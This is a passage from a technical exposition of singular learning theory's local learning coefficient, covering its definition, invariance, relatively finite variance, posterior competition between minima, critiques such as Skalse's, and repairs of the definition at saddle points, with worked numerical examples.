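F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The local free energy F_n(B) determines the posterior probability of the ball B, which is exp(F_n − F_n(B)). A neighbourhood with a lower local free energy therefore has more posterior probability.

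Applying Watanabe's formula to the restricted problem gives

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

provided that the log-likelihood ratios in the ball satisfy a condition called relatively finite variance. This formula is what entitles λ(w*) to the name of a learning coefficient.

Renormalizing the prior by using φ_B in place of φ divides the integral by V_B and so adds log V_B to the free energy. This term does not depend on n, so it can be included in the bounded remainder. The zeta function is multiplied by the constant 1/V_B, which does not change its poles.

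A constant can still be large in a network with many weights. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on the MNIST handwritten digits and estimated a local coefficient of about 1,000. With 60,000 training images, λ log n is about 11,000. Under a uniform prior, halving the radius of the ball changes log V_B by 1.9 million times log 2, or about 1.3 million. One should therefore compare the posterior probabilities of two neighbourhoods under the original prior φ, rather than under a separately normalized prior for each.

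Lau and colleagues illustrate such a comparison with

K(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 1)² (w₁² + w₂²)⁴

and a uniform prior. The zero set consists of the line w₁ = 1 and the origin. Near the line, K is quadratic in one direction, and the local free energy grows like ½ log n. Near the origin, K is close to the eighth power of the distance r, so the local coefficient is 2/8 and the local free energy grows like ¼ log n. If we ignore sampling noise and integrate exp(−nK), the leading terms are 2.8 n^(−1/2) for the whole line and 2.8 n^(−1/4) for the neighbourhood of the origin. With 10,000 samples, the single point at the origin thus attracts about ten times as much of the posterior as the entire line. Counting dimensions would have favoured the line.

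### The choice of ball

The notation λ(w*) omits the ball B, although the zeta function depends on it. By the theorem on minima, an integral over B gives the smallest pair (λ, m) among the points of B that have the same loss as w*. Another such point may have a smaller pair than w*.

To exclude this, Lau and colleagues assume that w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby: λ(w*) ≤ λ(P) whenever P lies in B and L(P) = L(w*). The first version of the paper includes this among the hypotheses on w*, while the appendix of the later version introduces it only for the free energy formula. The formula holds without it if one takes λ and m from the zeta function of the ball. The assumption ensures that the resulting λ belongs to w* and not to some other point.

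Strictly speaking, the inequality should also cover the multiplicity. For example, if K = x²y², w* = (0.1, 0) and the ball has radius 0.2, then every zero in the ball has λ = 1/2, so the assumption holds. But the ball contains the origin, where m = 2, while m = 1 at w*. The local free energy of the ball therefore grows like ½ log n − log log n, and using the multiplicity at w* would give the wrong second term.

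Both problems disappear if we can shrink the ball. The semicontinuity shown for K also holds for L − L(w*), which is analytic and, on B, non-negative, so points with the same loss as w* and close enough to it cannot have a smaller pair. A small enough ball around any local minimum therefore satisfies the assumption.

One can also define λ(w*) without choosing a ball. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, defines the threshold of a function f at a point as the supremum of the s > 0 for which |f|^(−s) has a finite integral over some neighbourhood of the point. For f = L − L(w*), the threshold at w* is λ(w*).

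For a ball of fixed radius, however, the assumption can fail. For K = x²(x² + y²)² and w* = (0, δ) with δ > 0, a ball of radius less than δ gives 1/2, the coefficient of w*, and a ball of radius greater than δ gives 1/3, that of the origin. At a radius of exactly δ, the origin lies on the edge of the ball, and in polar coordinates the ball is the region r ≤ 2δ sin θ with θ between 0 and π. With a uniform prior, the zeta function is then

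ζ(z, w*) = (1/(πδ²)) · (2δ)^(6z+2)/(6z + 2) · ∫₀^π (sin θ)^(6z+2) |cos θ|^(2z) dθ.

The integral over θ is finite at z = −1/3, so the largest pole is at z = −1/3 and the coefficient has already dropped to 1/3, its value at the origin.

No single radius gives the correct local coefficient at every point of the line x = 0. Any radius ρ gives the value 1/3 at every point of the line within ρ of the origin, although only the origin has that coefficient.

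A ball small enough to isolate w* in the limit of infinite data can be too small to give any information about w* at a realistic sample size. For δ = 0.1, a radius of 0.05 is small enough for the theorem, but K stays below 6 × 10⁻⁷ everywhere in this ball. With a million samples, nK is therefore less than 0.6, and the posterior is nearly flat across the ball. If we ignore sampling noise, the local free energy under the normalized prior exceeds nL_n(w*) by less than 0.6, whereas ½ log n is 6.9. The growth described by the coefficient 1/2 begins only when n is well above 1/(ρ²δ⁴), which here is 4 million. In practice, estimation methods replace the ball with a quadratic penalty on the distance from w*, so one chooses the strength of the penalty instead of a radius.

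### Invariance under changes of coordinates

Many different weights can describe the same function. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, one can multiply the weights into a unit by t > 0 and divide the weights out of it by t without changing the function. A measure of the function's complexity should not change either. The local learning coefficient stays the same under this rescaling because it is invariant under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse.

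The proof by Lau and colleagues compares volumes. Let h be such a change of coordinates near w*, and let L̃ be the loss in the new coordinates, so that L̃(h(w)) = L(w). Write V(ε) for the volume of the points near w* with L(w) − L(w*) < ε, and Ṽ(ε) for the corresponding volume around h(w*). The change-of-variables formula gives

Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dh(w)| dw,

where the integral runs over the points counted in V(ε) and Dh is the matrix of first derivatives of h. On a small closed neighbourhood, |det Dh| lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. Therefore

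c₁ V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂ V(ε).

Both volumes behave like a constant times ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). If their pairs (λ, m) differed, the ratio of the volumes would tend to zero or infinity as ε shrinks. This is impossible by the inequalities, so the pairs are equal. The image of a ball under h is usually not a ball, but it contains a small ball around h(w*) and lies inside a larger one. Once the neighbourhood is small enough, both balls have the same pair, so the image must have it too.

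Only the exponent is invariant. As Lau and colleagues point out, the volume V(ε) changes with the coordinates at every value of ε. Jaudon proves that the threshold stays the same even if the map h is not smooth, as long as h and its inverse stretch distances by at most a bounded factor.

Measures of flatness based on the Hessian of the loss lack this property, a point for which Lau and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues. In the two-weight linear network with true slope 1, where K = ½(ab − 1)², the weights (t, 1/t) compute the same function for every t. The Hessian at these weights has eigenvalues 0 and t² + 1/t², and the second is 2 at t = 1 and about 100 at t = 10. One common measure of sharpness is the average rise in loss when independent normal noise is added to each weight. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the rise is 0.01 at t = 1 and 0.5 at t = 10, so the same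 function appears fifty times sharper at t = 10, although the local pair is (1/2, 1) at both points.

Another measure, the log determinant of the Hessian, is undefined here because one eigenvalue is zero. In a regular model it is defined and appears in the constant term of the free energy, which is ½ log det H(w₀) − log φ(w₀) plus terms that depend only on d. A change of coordinates lowers the first part by log |det Dh|. If the prior density transforms along with the weights, the second part rises by the same amount, so the sum is invariant. A flatness measure that uses the determinant without the prior is not invariant.

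Changes of coordinates without a smooth inverse can alter the coefficient. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w in [0,1] that computes

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. If the truth is f₁, the coefficient is 1/2, and if the truth is f₂, it is 1/16. With v = w⁸ as the weight and a uniform prior on v, both coefficients would be 1/2. The inverse map, v^(1/8), is not smooth at zero, and a uniform prior on w piles up probability near v = 0, where the model computes f₂. Lau and colleagues conclude that the coefficient measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement, which can differ from the complexity of the function itself.

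### The trained parameter and the population minimum

The definition requires a minimum of the population loss L, but training uses the empirical loss L_n, which has different minima. In a regular model, the minimum of L_n is typically at a distance of order 1/√n from the minimum of L. Training also tends to stop before reaching an exact minimum of L_n.

Suppose training ends at a point ŵ where the gradient of L is small but not zero. Every ball around ŵ then contains points with lower loss. As ε shrinks to zero, the volume of the part of the ball where L(w) − L(ŵ) < ε approaches a positive number, so its exponent is 0 whatever the model, and the definition gives nothing useful at ŵ. A local learning coefficient "of the trained network" therefore has to mean the coefficient of a nearby population minimum w*.

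Replacing L by L_n in the definition would not solve the problem. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with mean a² + b² + c² and a true mean of zero, λ = 3/4 at the origin, the only population minimum, but the coefficient computed from L_n is either 1/2 or 3/2, however large the sample. Up to a constant, the empirical loss is ½(r² − X̄)², where r is the distance from the origin and X̄ is the sample mean. When X̄ is positive, as it is in about half of all samples, the minima of L_n form a sphere of radius √X̄ and the coefficient is 1/2. When X̄ is negative, the minimum is at the origin with positive curvature in all three directions, and the coefficient is 3/2.

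The population coefficient determines the log n term of the free energy even when the empirical loss has a different shape at its minimum. Substituting r² = s/√n in the integral of exp(−nL_n) gives n^(−3/4) times a random factor. This factor and its logarithm both stay bounded in probability, so the penalty is ¾ log n for either sign of X̄. The trained parameter can also lie much further from w* in this model than in a regular one. With a million samples, the radius of the sphere is typically about 0.03, compared with a typical error of 0.001 for the mean itself.

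Lau and colleagues handle the gap by assuming that the point with the lowest empirical loss in a ball around a given w* can stand in for w* in the estimate. But anyone who applies the method to a real network starts with a known ŵ and an unknown w*, and the ball may contain several candidates for w* with different coefficients. Later texts often pass over this step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states the condition that one can optimize the parameters until they converge to a local minimum. Hennick and De Baerdemacker define the coefficient at a parameter where K = 0, and then write λ(w_t) for the weights at time t of training, provided these lie near critical points.

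Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer a reason why estimates might be reliable anyway. They decompose the distribution of text sequences into patterns called modes and discard those of small amplitude to obtain an "effective" distribution. Under certain assumptions, they prove that estimates of the local coefficient are insensitive to the discarded modes. An estimate then describes the loss landscape of the effective distribution, and ŵ may be close to a minimum of that loss even if it is not a minimum of L. The argument therefore supports the estimates as estimates of the coefficient for the effective distribution, which need not equal the coefficient for the true distribution.

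A more radical option is to replace the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures volumes with a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, to study networks far from any local minimum of the loss. If the divergence is measured from the trained network's own output distribution, it is zero at ŵ and non-negative everywhere else, so ŵ is a minimum of the divergence even if it is not a minimum of the loss. The exponent then depends on how quickly the network's outputs change as the weights move away from ŵ, and the data matter only as the inputs on which the outputs are compared.

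## What the local coefficient guarantees at a local minimum with excess loss

Suppose w* is a true local minimum of the population loss, but other weights reach a lower loss. If the relatively finite variance condition holds near w*, λ(w*) sets the log n term of the local free energy, and so affects how much posterior probability the neighbourhood of w* has relative to another.

### Competition between two regions

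Let A and B be disjoint balls around local minima w_A and w_B. The posterior probability of a ball is proportional to the exponential of minus its local free energy, so the log odds of B against A are

F_n(A) − F_n(B) = −n[L_n(w_B) − L_n(w_A)] + (λ_A − λ_B) log n + smaller terms.

Suppose that the population loss at w_B exceeds the loss at w_A by δ. If we replace the empirical losses by their averages and ignore the smaller terms, B has more posterior probability than A as long as

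n / log n < (λ_A − λ_B)/δ.

Take an excess loss of δ = 0.01 and a coefficient that is smaller by 5 in region B. The right-hand side is then 500, and B leads until n reaches about 4,170. In nats, the units of the natural logarithm, the two terms compare as follows:

| n | Cost of the excess loss, 0.01n | Saving from the lower coefficient, 5 log n | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 31.1 | 26.1 |
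| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 24.5 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | −53.9 |
| 100,000 | 1,000.0 | 57.6 | −942.4 |

A lead of 24.5 nats means odds of about 45 billion to one. But the penalty from excess loss grows in proportion to n, while the reduction from a lower coefficient grows only like log n, so a lower coefficient can't make up for a higher loss once n is large enough. Bounded terms can delay the crossover but not prevent it. If they favoured B by 100 nats, the crossover would move from 4,170 to about 14,800 samples.

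The worse minimum is never favored, at any sample size, if (λ_A − λ_B)/δ is less than e, or about 2.72, because n/log n is always at least e. In the earlier one-parameter example, with a coefficient of 1/4 at an excess loss of 8/15 and 1/2 at the global minimum, this ratio is only 0.47. In large networks, the difference between the coefficients can be much larger. If it is 100 and the excess loss is again 0.01, the crossover comes at about 117,000 samples, nearly twice the size of the MNIST training set.

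The empirical losses also fluctuate. Over n samples, the difference between the two total losses has mean nδ and standard deviation σ√n, where σ² is the variance of log [p(X|w_A)/p(X|w_B)]. If w_A reproduces the truth and the two distributions are close, σ² is about 2δ, so σ is about 0.14 here. The noise at the crossover is then about 9 nats, enough to shift the crossover by roughly 1,000 samples in either direction. If neither minimum reproduces the truth, σ can be much larger. With σ = 1, the noise at n = 10,000 is 100 nats, as large as the mean difference nδ. The posterior then reliably favors the better minimum only when n is well above (σ/δ)² = 10,000.

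*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* ranks regions of "comparable" training loss by the term (λ_A − λ_B) log n alone. This ranking is reliable only if the losses agree to within about (λ_A − λ_B) log n / n, which is 0.0046 nats per sample when the coefficients differ by 5 and there are 10,000 samples.

### Relatively finite variance

Relatively finite variance, the condition for the free energy expansion, concerns the log-likelihood ratio r(x, w) = log [p(x|w*)/p(x|w)], whose mean under the truth is L(w) − L(w*). Lau and colleagues state the condition in two parts, which for a ball B around w* are:

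1. All parameters in B with the same loss as w* give the same distribution.
2. There is a constant c > 0 such that E[r(X, w)] ≥ c E[r(X, w)²] for every w in B.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) shows that the inequality implies the uniqueness. If w has the same loss as w*, the left side is zero, so r² has mean zero and the two distributions agree.

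Moving from w* to w raises the total loss over n samples by nE[r] on average, with random fluctuations of at most about √(nE[r²]). Where the average rise is of order one, the inequality limits the fluctuations to order one as well, so they contribute only to the bounded remainder.

If w* reproduces the truth, the inequality holds automatically. In that case the mean of e^(−r) is ∫ p(x|w) dx = 1, so we can add e^(−r) − 1 to r without changing its mean:

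E[r] = E[r + e^(−r) − 1].

The function t + e^(−t) − 1 is never negative and behaves like t²/2 near zero. For |t| ≤ 1 it is at least 0.36t², so E[r] ≥ 0.36 E[r²] wherever |r| stays below 1. Watanabe (2010) uses this argument in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*.

The argument fails at a minimum with excess loss because p(x|w*) is not the truth. Other weights may reproduce the truth, but they lie outside the ball. For a small step h away from w*, r is −h·∇log p(x|w*) to first order. This first-order term has mean zero because w* is a critical point, and its mean square is hᵀIh, where I is the matrix E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ] at w*. The second-order term in the mean of r is ½hᵀJh, where J is the Hessian of L. If w* reproduces the truth, I and J are equal. At a minimum with excess loss they usually differ, and J can vanish in a direction where I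 does not. Along that direction, the mean of r shrinks at least as fast as the fourth power of the length of h, while the mean of r² shrinks only as the square, so no constant c can satisfy the inequality.

In Watanabe's one-parameter example, the truth is a standard normal distribution in the plane, and the model is a normal distribution with mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)) and the same covariance. The squared distance of this mean from the origin is a⁴ + 1, so K = ½(a⁴ + 1), which has its minimum of ½ at a = 0. Near this minimum, the curve of means almost follows the unit circle around the true mean. Moving along the curve changes the distribution at first order in a but its distance from the truth only at fourth order, so E[r²] ≈ a² while E[r] = a⁴/2.

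The local coefficient at a = 0 is 1/4 by the definition, but the local free energy does not grow like ¼ log n. The sample mean differs slightly from the true mean, which adds about −√n ξa to the total loss along the curve, where ξ is a standard normal variable. Together with the na⁴/2 term, this puts the minimum at a distance of order n^(−1/6), where the total loss is about 0.6|ξ|^(4/3) n^(1/3) lower than at a = 0. With a million samples and ξ = 1, this difference is 60 nats, while ¼ log n is 3.5. If the curve followed the circle more closely, so that the loss rose like a^(2k), the difference would be of order n^((k−1)/(2k−1)), with an exponent that approaches 1/2 for large k.

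The condition of relatively finite variance holds at many minima with excess loss. It holds if J is invertible, in which case λ(w*) = d/2. It also holds if the minimizers near w* form a smooth set on which the distribution stays the same, and the loss is quadratic in every direction away from that set. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks produces sets of this kind. More generally, Watanabe calls a problem renormalizable if, near the minimum, L(w) − L(w*) is at least a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(x|w*) to p(x|w), and he shows that this is enough for the usual theory to apply. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for networks trained on real data.

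### Several distributions that tie for best

If two different distributions have the same lowest loss, the first part of the condition fails. Nagayasu and Watanabe study the case of finitely many such distributions, each in its own region where the condition holds. One of their examples is a regression problem on the interval [−2, 2]. The true function rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0, and the model is a single sigmoid unit σ(ax + b). This unit can fit the rise or the fall but not both. By symmetry, the two fits are equally good, and their parameters, found numerically, are (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71).

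The marginal likelihood is a sum with one term for each region. The empirical losses of the regions differ by amounts of order 1/√n, so the total losses differ by amounts of order √n, and the region that happens to fit the sample best dominates the sum. For the expected free energy, Nagayasu and Watanabe obtain

E[F_n] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here w₀ is any of the best parameters, and μ is the expected maximum of correlated normal variables, one for each distribution. The number λ̂ is the average of the regions' coefficients, weighted by each region's probability of having the lowest empirical loss, and m̂ is the average of their multiplicities with the same weights. For two regions, μ = σ/√(2π), where σ is again the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio between them.

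In such a tie, the coefficients hardly influence which region wins when n is large. Suppose they differ by 5 and σ = 1. The region with the lower coefficient then leads by 5 log n plus normal noise with standard deviation √n. Its probability of being ahead is 99% at n = 100, 68% at n = 10,000 and 53% at n = 1,000,000. If the two regions contain the same distribution, the noise cancels, and the region with the lower coefficient takes almost all of the pair's posterior probability as n grows.

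Shrinking the ball usually excludes a tied distribution, but not if the ties form a continuum. Let the truth again be a standard normal distribution in the plane, and let the model have mean (1 + s²)(cos t, sin t) and the same covariance. All points with s = 0 have K = ½ and local coefficient ½, but each value of t gives a different distribution. In a ball of small radius ρ, one end of the available arc fits the sample best, which lowers the local free energy by about ρ|ξ|√n. For ρ = 0.1 and n = 10⁶, this reduction is typically about 80 nats, whereas ½ log n is only 6.9. The reduction is of order √n for every fixed radius.

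### How large n has to be

These results hold for a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorems of singular learning theory (SLT) but expresses doubt that networks with very many parameters ever reach this limit. It argues that the number of samples required can, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. It also argues that exact degeneracy is fragile, because almost any small change in the loss makes its Hessian positive definite, apart from directions that the architecture itself leaves flat.

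The one-parameter loss K = w⁴ + εw², with ε > 0, illustrates the fragility. Its coefficient is 1/2, however small ε is. But the free energy grows like ¼ log n until n reaches about 1/ε², which is a million for ε = 0.001. Measuring the growth at smaller n would give 1/4 instead of 1/2.

The essay concedes that worst-case bounds often do not matter in practice, but it offers a counterexample, the factorization of a matrix whose singular values follow a power law, as those of trained weight matrices roughly do. Setting the small singular values to zero gives a degenerate model that, according to the essay, fails to predict the free energy even to first order. The essay leaves out the calculation, so the example is hard to assess. If the example is right, a coefficient measured at realistic n can still describe the posterior's behavior at that scale, but it need not equal the exponent in the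 definition. The effective distribution of Chen and Murfet allows the measured and defined values to differ in a similar way.

### The global coefficient

Since the theorem on minima covers only parameters with the lowest loss, the local coefficient at a minimum with excess loss gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the global one. Even at an optimal parameter, the two coefficients need not be close. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares estimates at randomly chosen optimal parameters of linear networks with the known global coefficient. Furman and Lau write that they expect the local and global values to be close but are not certain.

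### Prediction error

In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré cites the λ/n formula for the average error of the Bayesian predictor to show that singular learning theory does have results about generalization. He adds that practitioners usually train a single network by gradient descent instead of averaging over a posterior, and that they often care about other things, such as behaviour at small sample sizes.

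In the local version, the predictor averages over the posterior inside a ball around w*. Under relatively finite variance, its expected loss is L(w*) + λ(w*)/n plus smaller terms. The coefficient therefore measures how fast the expected loss approaches L(w*) as n grows, but not how low L(w*) is.

For the two regions above, this formula gives a different crossover from the free energy. The expected loss of the predictor from B is higher by 0.01 − 5/n, so B predicts better only while n is below 500. Between 500 and about 4,170 samples, the posterior therefore favours the region that predicts worse. This happens because the free energy adds up the errors made in predicting each data point from the ones before it. B accumulates less error over the first 500 predictions, and it takes thousands more for its higher error after that to cancel the difference.

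A useless network can have a very low coefficient. One example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a single output with a bias, and normal noise of variance 1, in which every hidden unit receives negative input on all the data. The hidden units then output zero, and the network computes a constant, the output bias. Small changes to the other weights have no effect, so if the bias has its best value, this is a local minimum, and the coefficient is 1/2 even if the network has a million weights. Relatively finite variance also holds. But because the output does not depend on the input, the excess loss is 1/2 if the function to be learned has variance 1.

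The error of a single set of weights depends on more than the local coefficient, even when measured relative to L(w*). The nearest Bayesian counterpart to a trained network is a parameter drawn at random from the posterior. When the usual theory applies, Watanabe finds that the expected loss of such a parameter is L(w*) + (λ + ν)/n to leading order, where ν is called the singular fluctuation. If J is invertible, ν is half the trace of IJ⁻¹. For a realizable truth, I = J, so ν equals d/2, the same as λ. At a minimum with excess loss, ν can be much larger. For example, if the model has one parameter, with I = 1 and J = 0.01, then λ is 1/2 and ν is 50.

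### Stochastic gradient descent

The result of gradient descent depends on where training starts and on what lies between two regions, but their posterior odds depend on neither. At n = 10,000, region B in the example trails by 54 nats, yet gradient descent that starts close enough to w_B still ends there. Lau and colleagues note that theorems establish the role of the coefficient only for Bayesian learning, though they "suspect" it extends to stochastic gradient descent.

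The growth of n is also different from the progress of training. The theory describes how the posterior changes as data arrive, whereas a network usually trains on a fixed data set. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore separates the question of which region has more posterior probability from the question of when training moves from one region to another. It justifies using the posterior with an approximation from earlier work, in which gradient descent with a constant step size and noise resembles sampling from a tempered posterior. How well this approximation works for real networks has to be tested empirically.

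### Simple functions

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues against treating a low coefficient as a sign that the network has learned a simple function, as people sometimes do. He argues that the coefficient depends on the architecture as well as the function, so the same function can have a high coefficient in one model and a low one in another. If so, the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize, because that depends on which functions the architecture makes easy.

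His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

A commenter on the post was unsure whether the zero function or x⁴ has the lower coefficient here. By the rules for sums and products, the two are equal. With normal noise and at least five distinct inputs, K is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients, which share no parameters. If a coefficient's true value is nonzero, its squared error contributes 1/2 because the error's zero set is smooth. If the true value is zero, the squared error is a product of squares, which also contributes 1/2. Every polynomial therefore has λ = 5/2. The zero function and x⁴ differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for the zero function and 7 for x⁴, so the free energy of the zero function is lower by 4 log log n, or about 10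 nats at a million samples.

Lau and colleagues accept much of the objection. They distinguish complexity relative to a model, which the local coefficient measures, from the complexity of the task itself, such as Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes a function). They also agree with Skalse that it would be circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by a preference for low coefficients. Their example is the earlier model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), in which the random lookup table f₂ has a coefficient of 1/16 and the simple function f₁ has a coefficient of 1/2. If K is scaled so that its largest value is 1 and the prior is uniform, 42% of the parameters come within 10⁻⁶ of the lookup table, but only about 0.01% come that close to the simple function.

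Both examples are artificial, as Skalse and Lau et al. each acknowledge about their own. Lau et al. suggest, as a direction for research, that the weights of a real network act more like source code than like tuning constants, so the coefficient might depend less on the model. Another commenter on Skalse's post gives a more concrete reason. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the model has four, the spare unit creates extra directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output, and these lower the coefficient. Replying to a similar point, Skalse says that simpler functions probably do have more of this freedom in neural networks, but that this depends on how the parameters represent functions. The spare-unit argument also assumes that the network has learned the true function. At a minimum with excess loss, units can be redundant because the network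 has failed to use them, as in the ReLU network that computes a constant.

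## Saddle points, where the definition fails, and the proposed repairs

The definition of the local learning coefficient needs a ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss than w*. At a saddle the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so no ball meets this condition. Networks can come close to saddles during training, and Furman and Lau study linear networks whose training path passes near a series of them. The two main ways to get a number at a saddle anyway are to take the absolute value of the loss difference or to replace the loss with the divergence from the network's own output.

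### The local free energy at a saddle

The simplest saddle is L(w) − L(w*) = x² − y². In a disc of radius r around it, every point with |x| < |y| has a lower loss than the centre, and these points fill half the disc. Under a uniform prior on the disc, the volume of the region L(w) − L(w*) < ε therefore tends to ½ instead of 0 as ε shrinks, so its exponent is 0. The zeta function also fails, because over half of the disc it integrates complex powers of negative numbers.

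The free energy shows what goes wrong. If we ignore sampling noise and divide the local marginal likelihood by exp(−nL_n(w*)), polar coordinates give

(1/u) ∫₀ᵘ I₀(t) dt, with u = nr²,

where I₀(t) is the average of exp(t cos θ) over all angles θ. For the minimum x² + y², the same calculation gives (1 − e^(−u))/u. With r = 0.1, the local free energy minus nL_n(w*) is:

| n | Minimum, x² + y² | Saddle, x² − y² |
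|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −5.7 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | −92.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2 | −9,985.3 |

At the minimum, the difference grows like log n, as it should for λ = 1. At the saddle it is negative for every n, because I₀ is never below 1. For large n it behaves like

F_n(B) − nL_n(w*) = −nr² + (3/2) log n + constant.

Dividing by log n gives −10 at 10,000 samples and −723 at a million, whereas at a minimum of the loss it would estimate the coefficient. Sampling noise adds a term of order √n, which cannot offset the term of order n.

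The coefficient 3/2 in this formula comes mainly from the edge of the disc, not from the saddle. The posterior concentrates at the two points of the edge where the loss is lowest, (0, r) and (0, −r). At n = 10,000 it typically lies within about 0.0005 of the edge. From each point, the loss rises linearly towards the inside of the disc, which contributes 1 to the coefficient, and quadratically along the edge, which contributes ½. If we replace the disc with a square whose corners are (0, ±r) and (±r, 0), the same saddle gives 2. In d dimensions, a ball around a saddle with an invertible Hessian and a single steepest direction of descent gives (d + 1)/2. This is more than d/2, the most an interior minimum can have under a positive prior.

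The free energy formula relies on relatively finite variance, which bounds the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio by a constant multiple of its mean. This condition also excludes saddles, because the mean is negative at some points near a saddle and the mean square never is. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with the regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the current policy's. Their theorem assumes a local minimum of the regret and a similar bound on a mean square, so it does not cover saddles either. They add that the formula holds at every local minimum without the variance condition if the exact regret is used instead of its estimate from data. Removing the noise does not help at a saddle, because the problem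 already appears in the table above, which contains no noise.

A shallow saddle can look like a minimum until n is large. Let L(w) − L(w*) = x² − δy² + y⁴ with a small δ > 0. The origin is a saddle between two minima at y = ±√(δ/2), where the loss is only δ²/4 lower. For δ = 0.01, the total difference in loss reaches one nat only at 40,000 samples. With far fewer samples, the free energy around the origin grows like ¾ log n, as it would for the degenerate minimum x² + y⁴. As n grows well past 40,000, the posterior moves to the two minima. A sampler started at a deeper saddle trains the network further, which Elliott and colleagues list among the pitfalls of estimation.

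### Taking the absolute value

The simplest repair is to define the zeta function with |L(w) − L(w*)|. Jaudon's definition of the threshold already uses an absolute value, so it applies at a saddle without any change. For x² − y², the coordinates s = x − y and t = x + y turn the function into st. On the square where |s| and |t| are at most 1, with a uniform prior, the zeta function is

ζ(z) = ¼ ∫∫ |s|^z |t|^z ds dt = 1/(z + 1)².

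This gives λ = 1 and m = 2, compared with λ = 1 and m = 1 for x² + y². The multiplicity is larger because the loss equals L(w*) along the two lines x = y and x = −y. The region |L(w) − L(w*)| < ε extends along these lines, so its volume is ε(1 + log(1/ε)) instead of a multiple of ε.

This coefficient is still invariant under smooth changes of coordinates, but it no longer describes the posterior. The integral of exp(−n|L(w) − L(w*)|) shrinks like n^(−1) log n, as the pair (1, 2) predicts, but it penalizes lower loss than L(w*) as much as higher loss, which no Bayesian learner does. One could also remove from the ball all points with lower loss than w*. For x² − y², this leaves the pair at (1, 2), and the coefficient again describes a posterior, but one whose prior excludes every point that improves on w*.

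In higher dimensions the absolute value has a more serious defect, because it makes the coefficient at most 1 at any saddle, however many weights there are. Arbitrarily close to w* there is a small ball where the loss is below L(w*) and another where it is above. Consider parallel line segments joining the two balls. On each segment the loss equals L(w*) at some point, and at distance t from that point |L − L(w*)| is at most a constant times t. Since ∫ dt/t diverges at zero, the integral of 1/|L − L(w*)| along each segment is infinite. The segments fill a set of positive volume, so the integral over any neighbourhood of w* is also infinite, and λ cannot exceed 1.

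Polar coordinates give the exact value for a saddle with an invertible Hessian in d dimensions. The radial integral has its largest pole at −d/2, and the angular integral has its largest at −1. For three or more weights, the pair is therefore (1, 1), however many directions go up or down. A point with a nonzero gradient also has the pair (1, 1), because |L − L(w*)| behaves like |x| there, so the repaired coefficient cannot be used to distinguish such a saddle from a point that is not critical. For a network with a million weights, the coefficient would be 500,000 at a minimum with an invertible Hessian but 1 at a saddle with an invertible Hessian and only one descending direction.

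### Divergence from the network's own output

The other repair, which came up earlier, replaces the truth with the network's own output distribution p(x|ŵ), where ŵ stands for its current weights. The divergence

D(w) = ∫ p(x|ŵ) log [p(x|ŵ) / p(x|w)] dx

has a global minimum at ŵ, even if ŵ is a saddle of the loss. Call the learning coefficient of D near ŵ the own-output coefficient. For regression with normal noise of variance 1, D(w) is half the mean squared difference between the outputs at w and at ŵ.

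The two-weight network f(x) = abx with target x, for which K = ½(ab − 1)², shows the effect. The derivatives of K with respect to a and b are (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a, so the critical points are the hyperbola ab = 1 and the origin. At the origin,

K(a, b) − K(0, 0) = −ab + ½a²b².

The loss falls along a = b and rises along a = −b, so the origin is a saddle point and the original definition does not apply there. Near the origin, the absolute value of the loss difference behaves like |ab|, which gives λ = 1 and m = 2. The network outputs zero for every input at the origin, so D(a, b) = ½a²b², which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. The same model has this second pair when the true slope is 0.

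Furman and Lau use this repair to follow linear networks through training. At each measured step t, they keep the inputs X, replace the labels with the network's current outputs f(X, w_t), and run the usual estimator. They describe this as treating the network at w_t as the true distribution, which makes the truth realizable. Relatively finite variance then also holds automatically, and the free energy formula applies to data that the network itself would generate.

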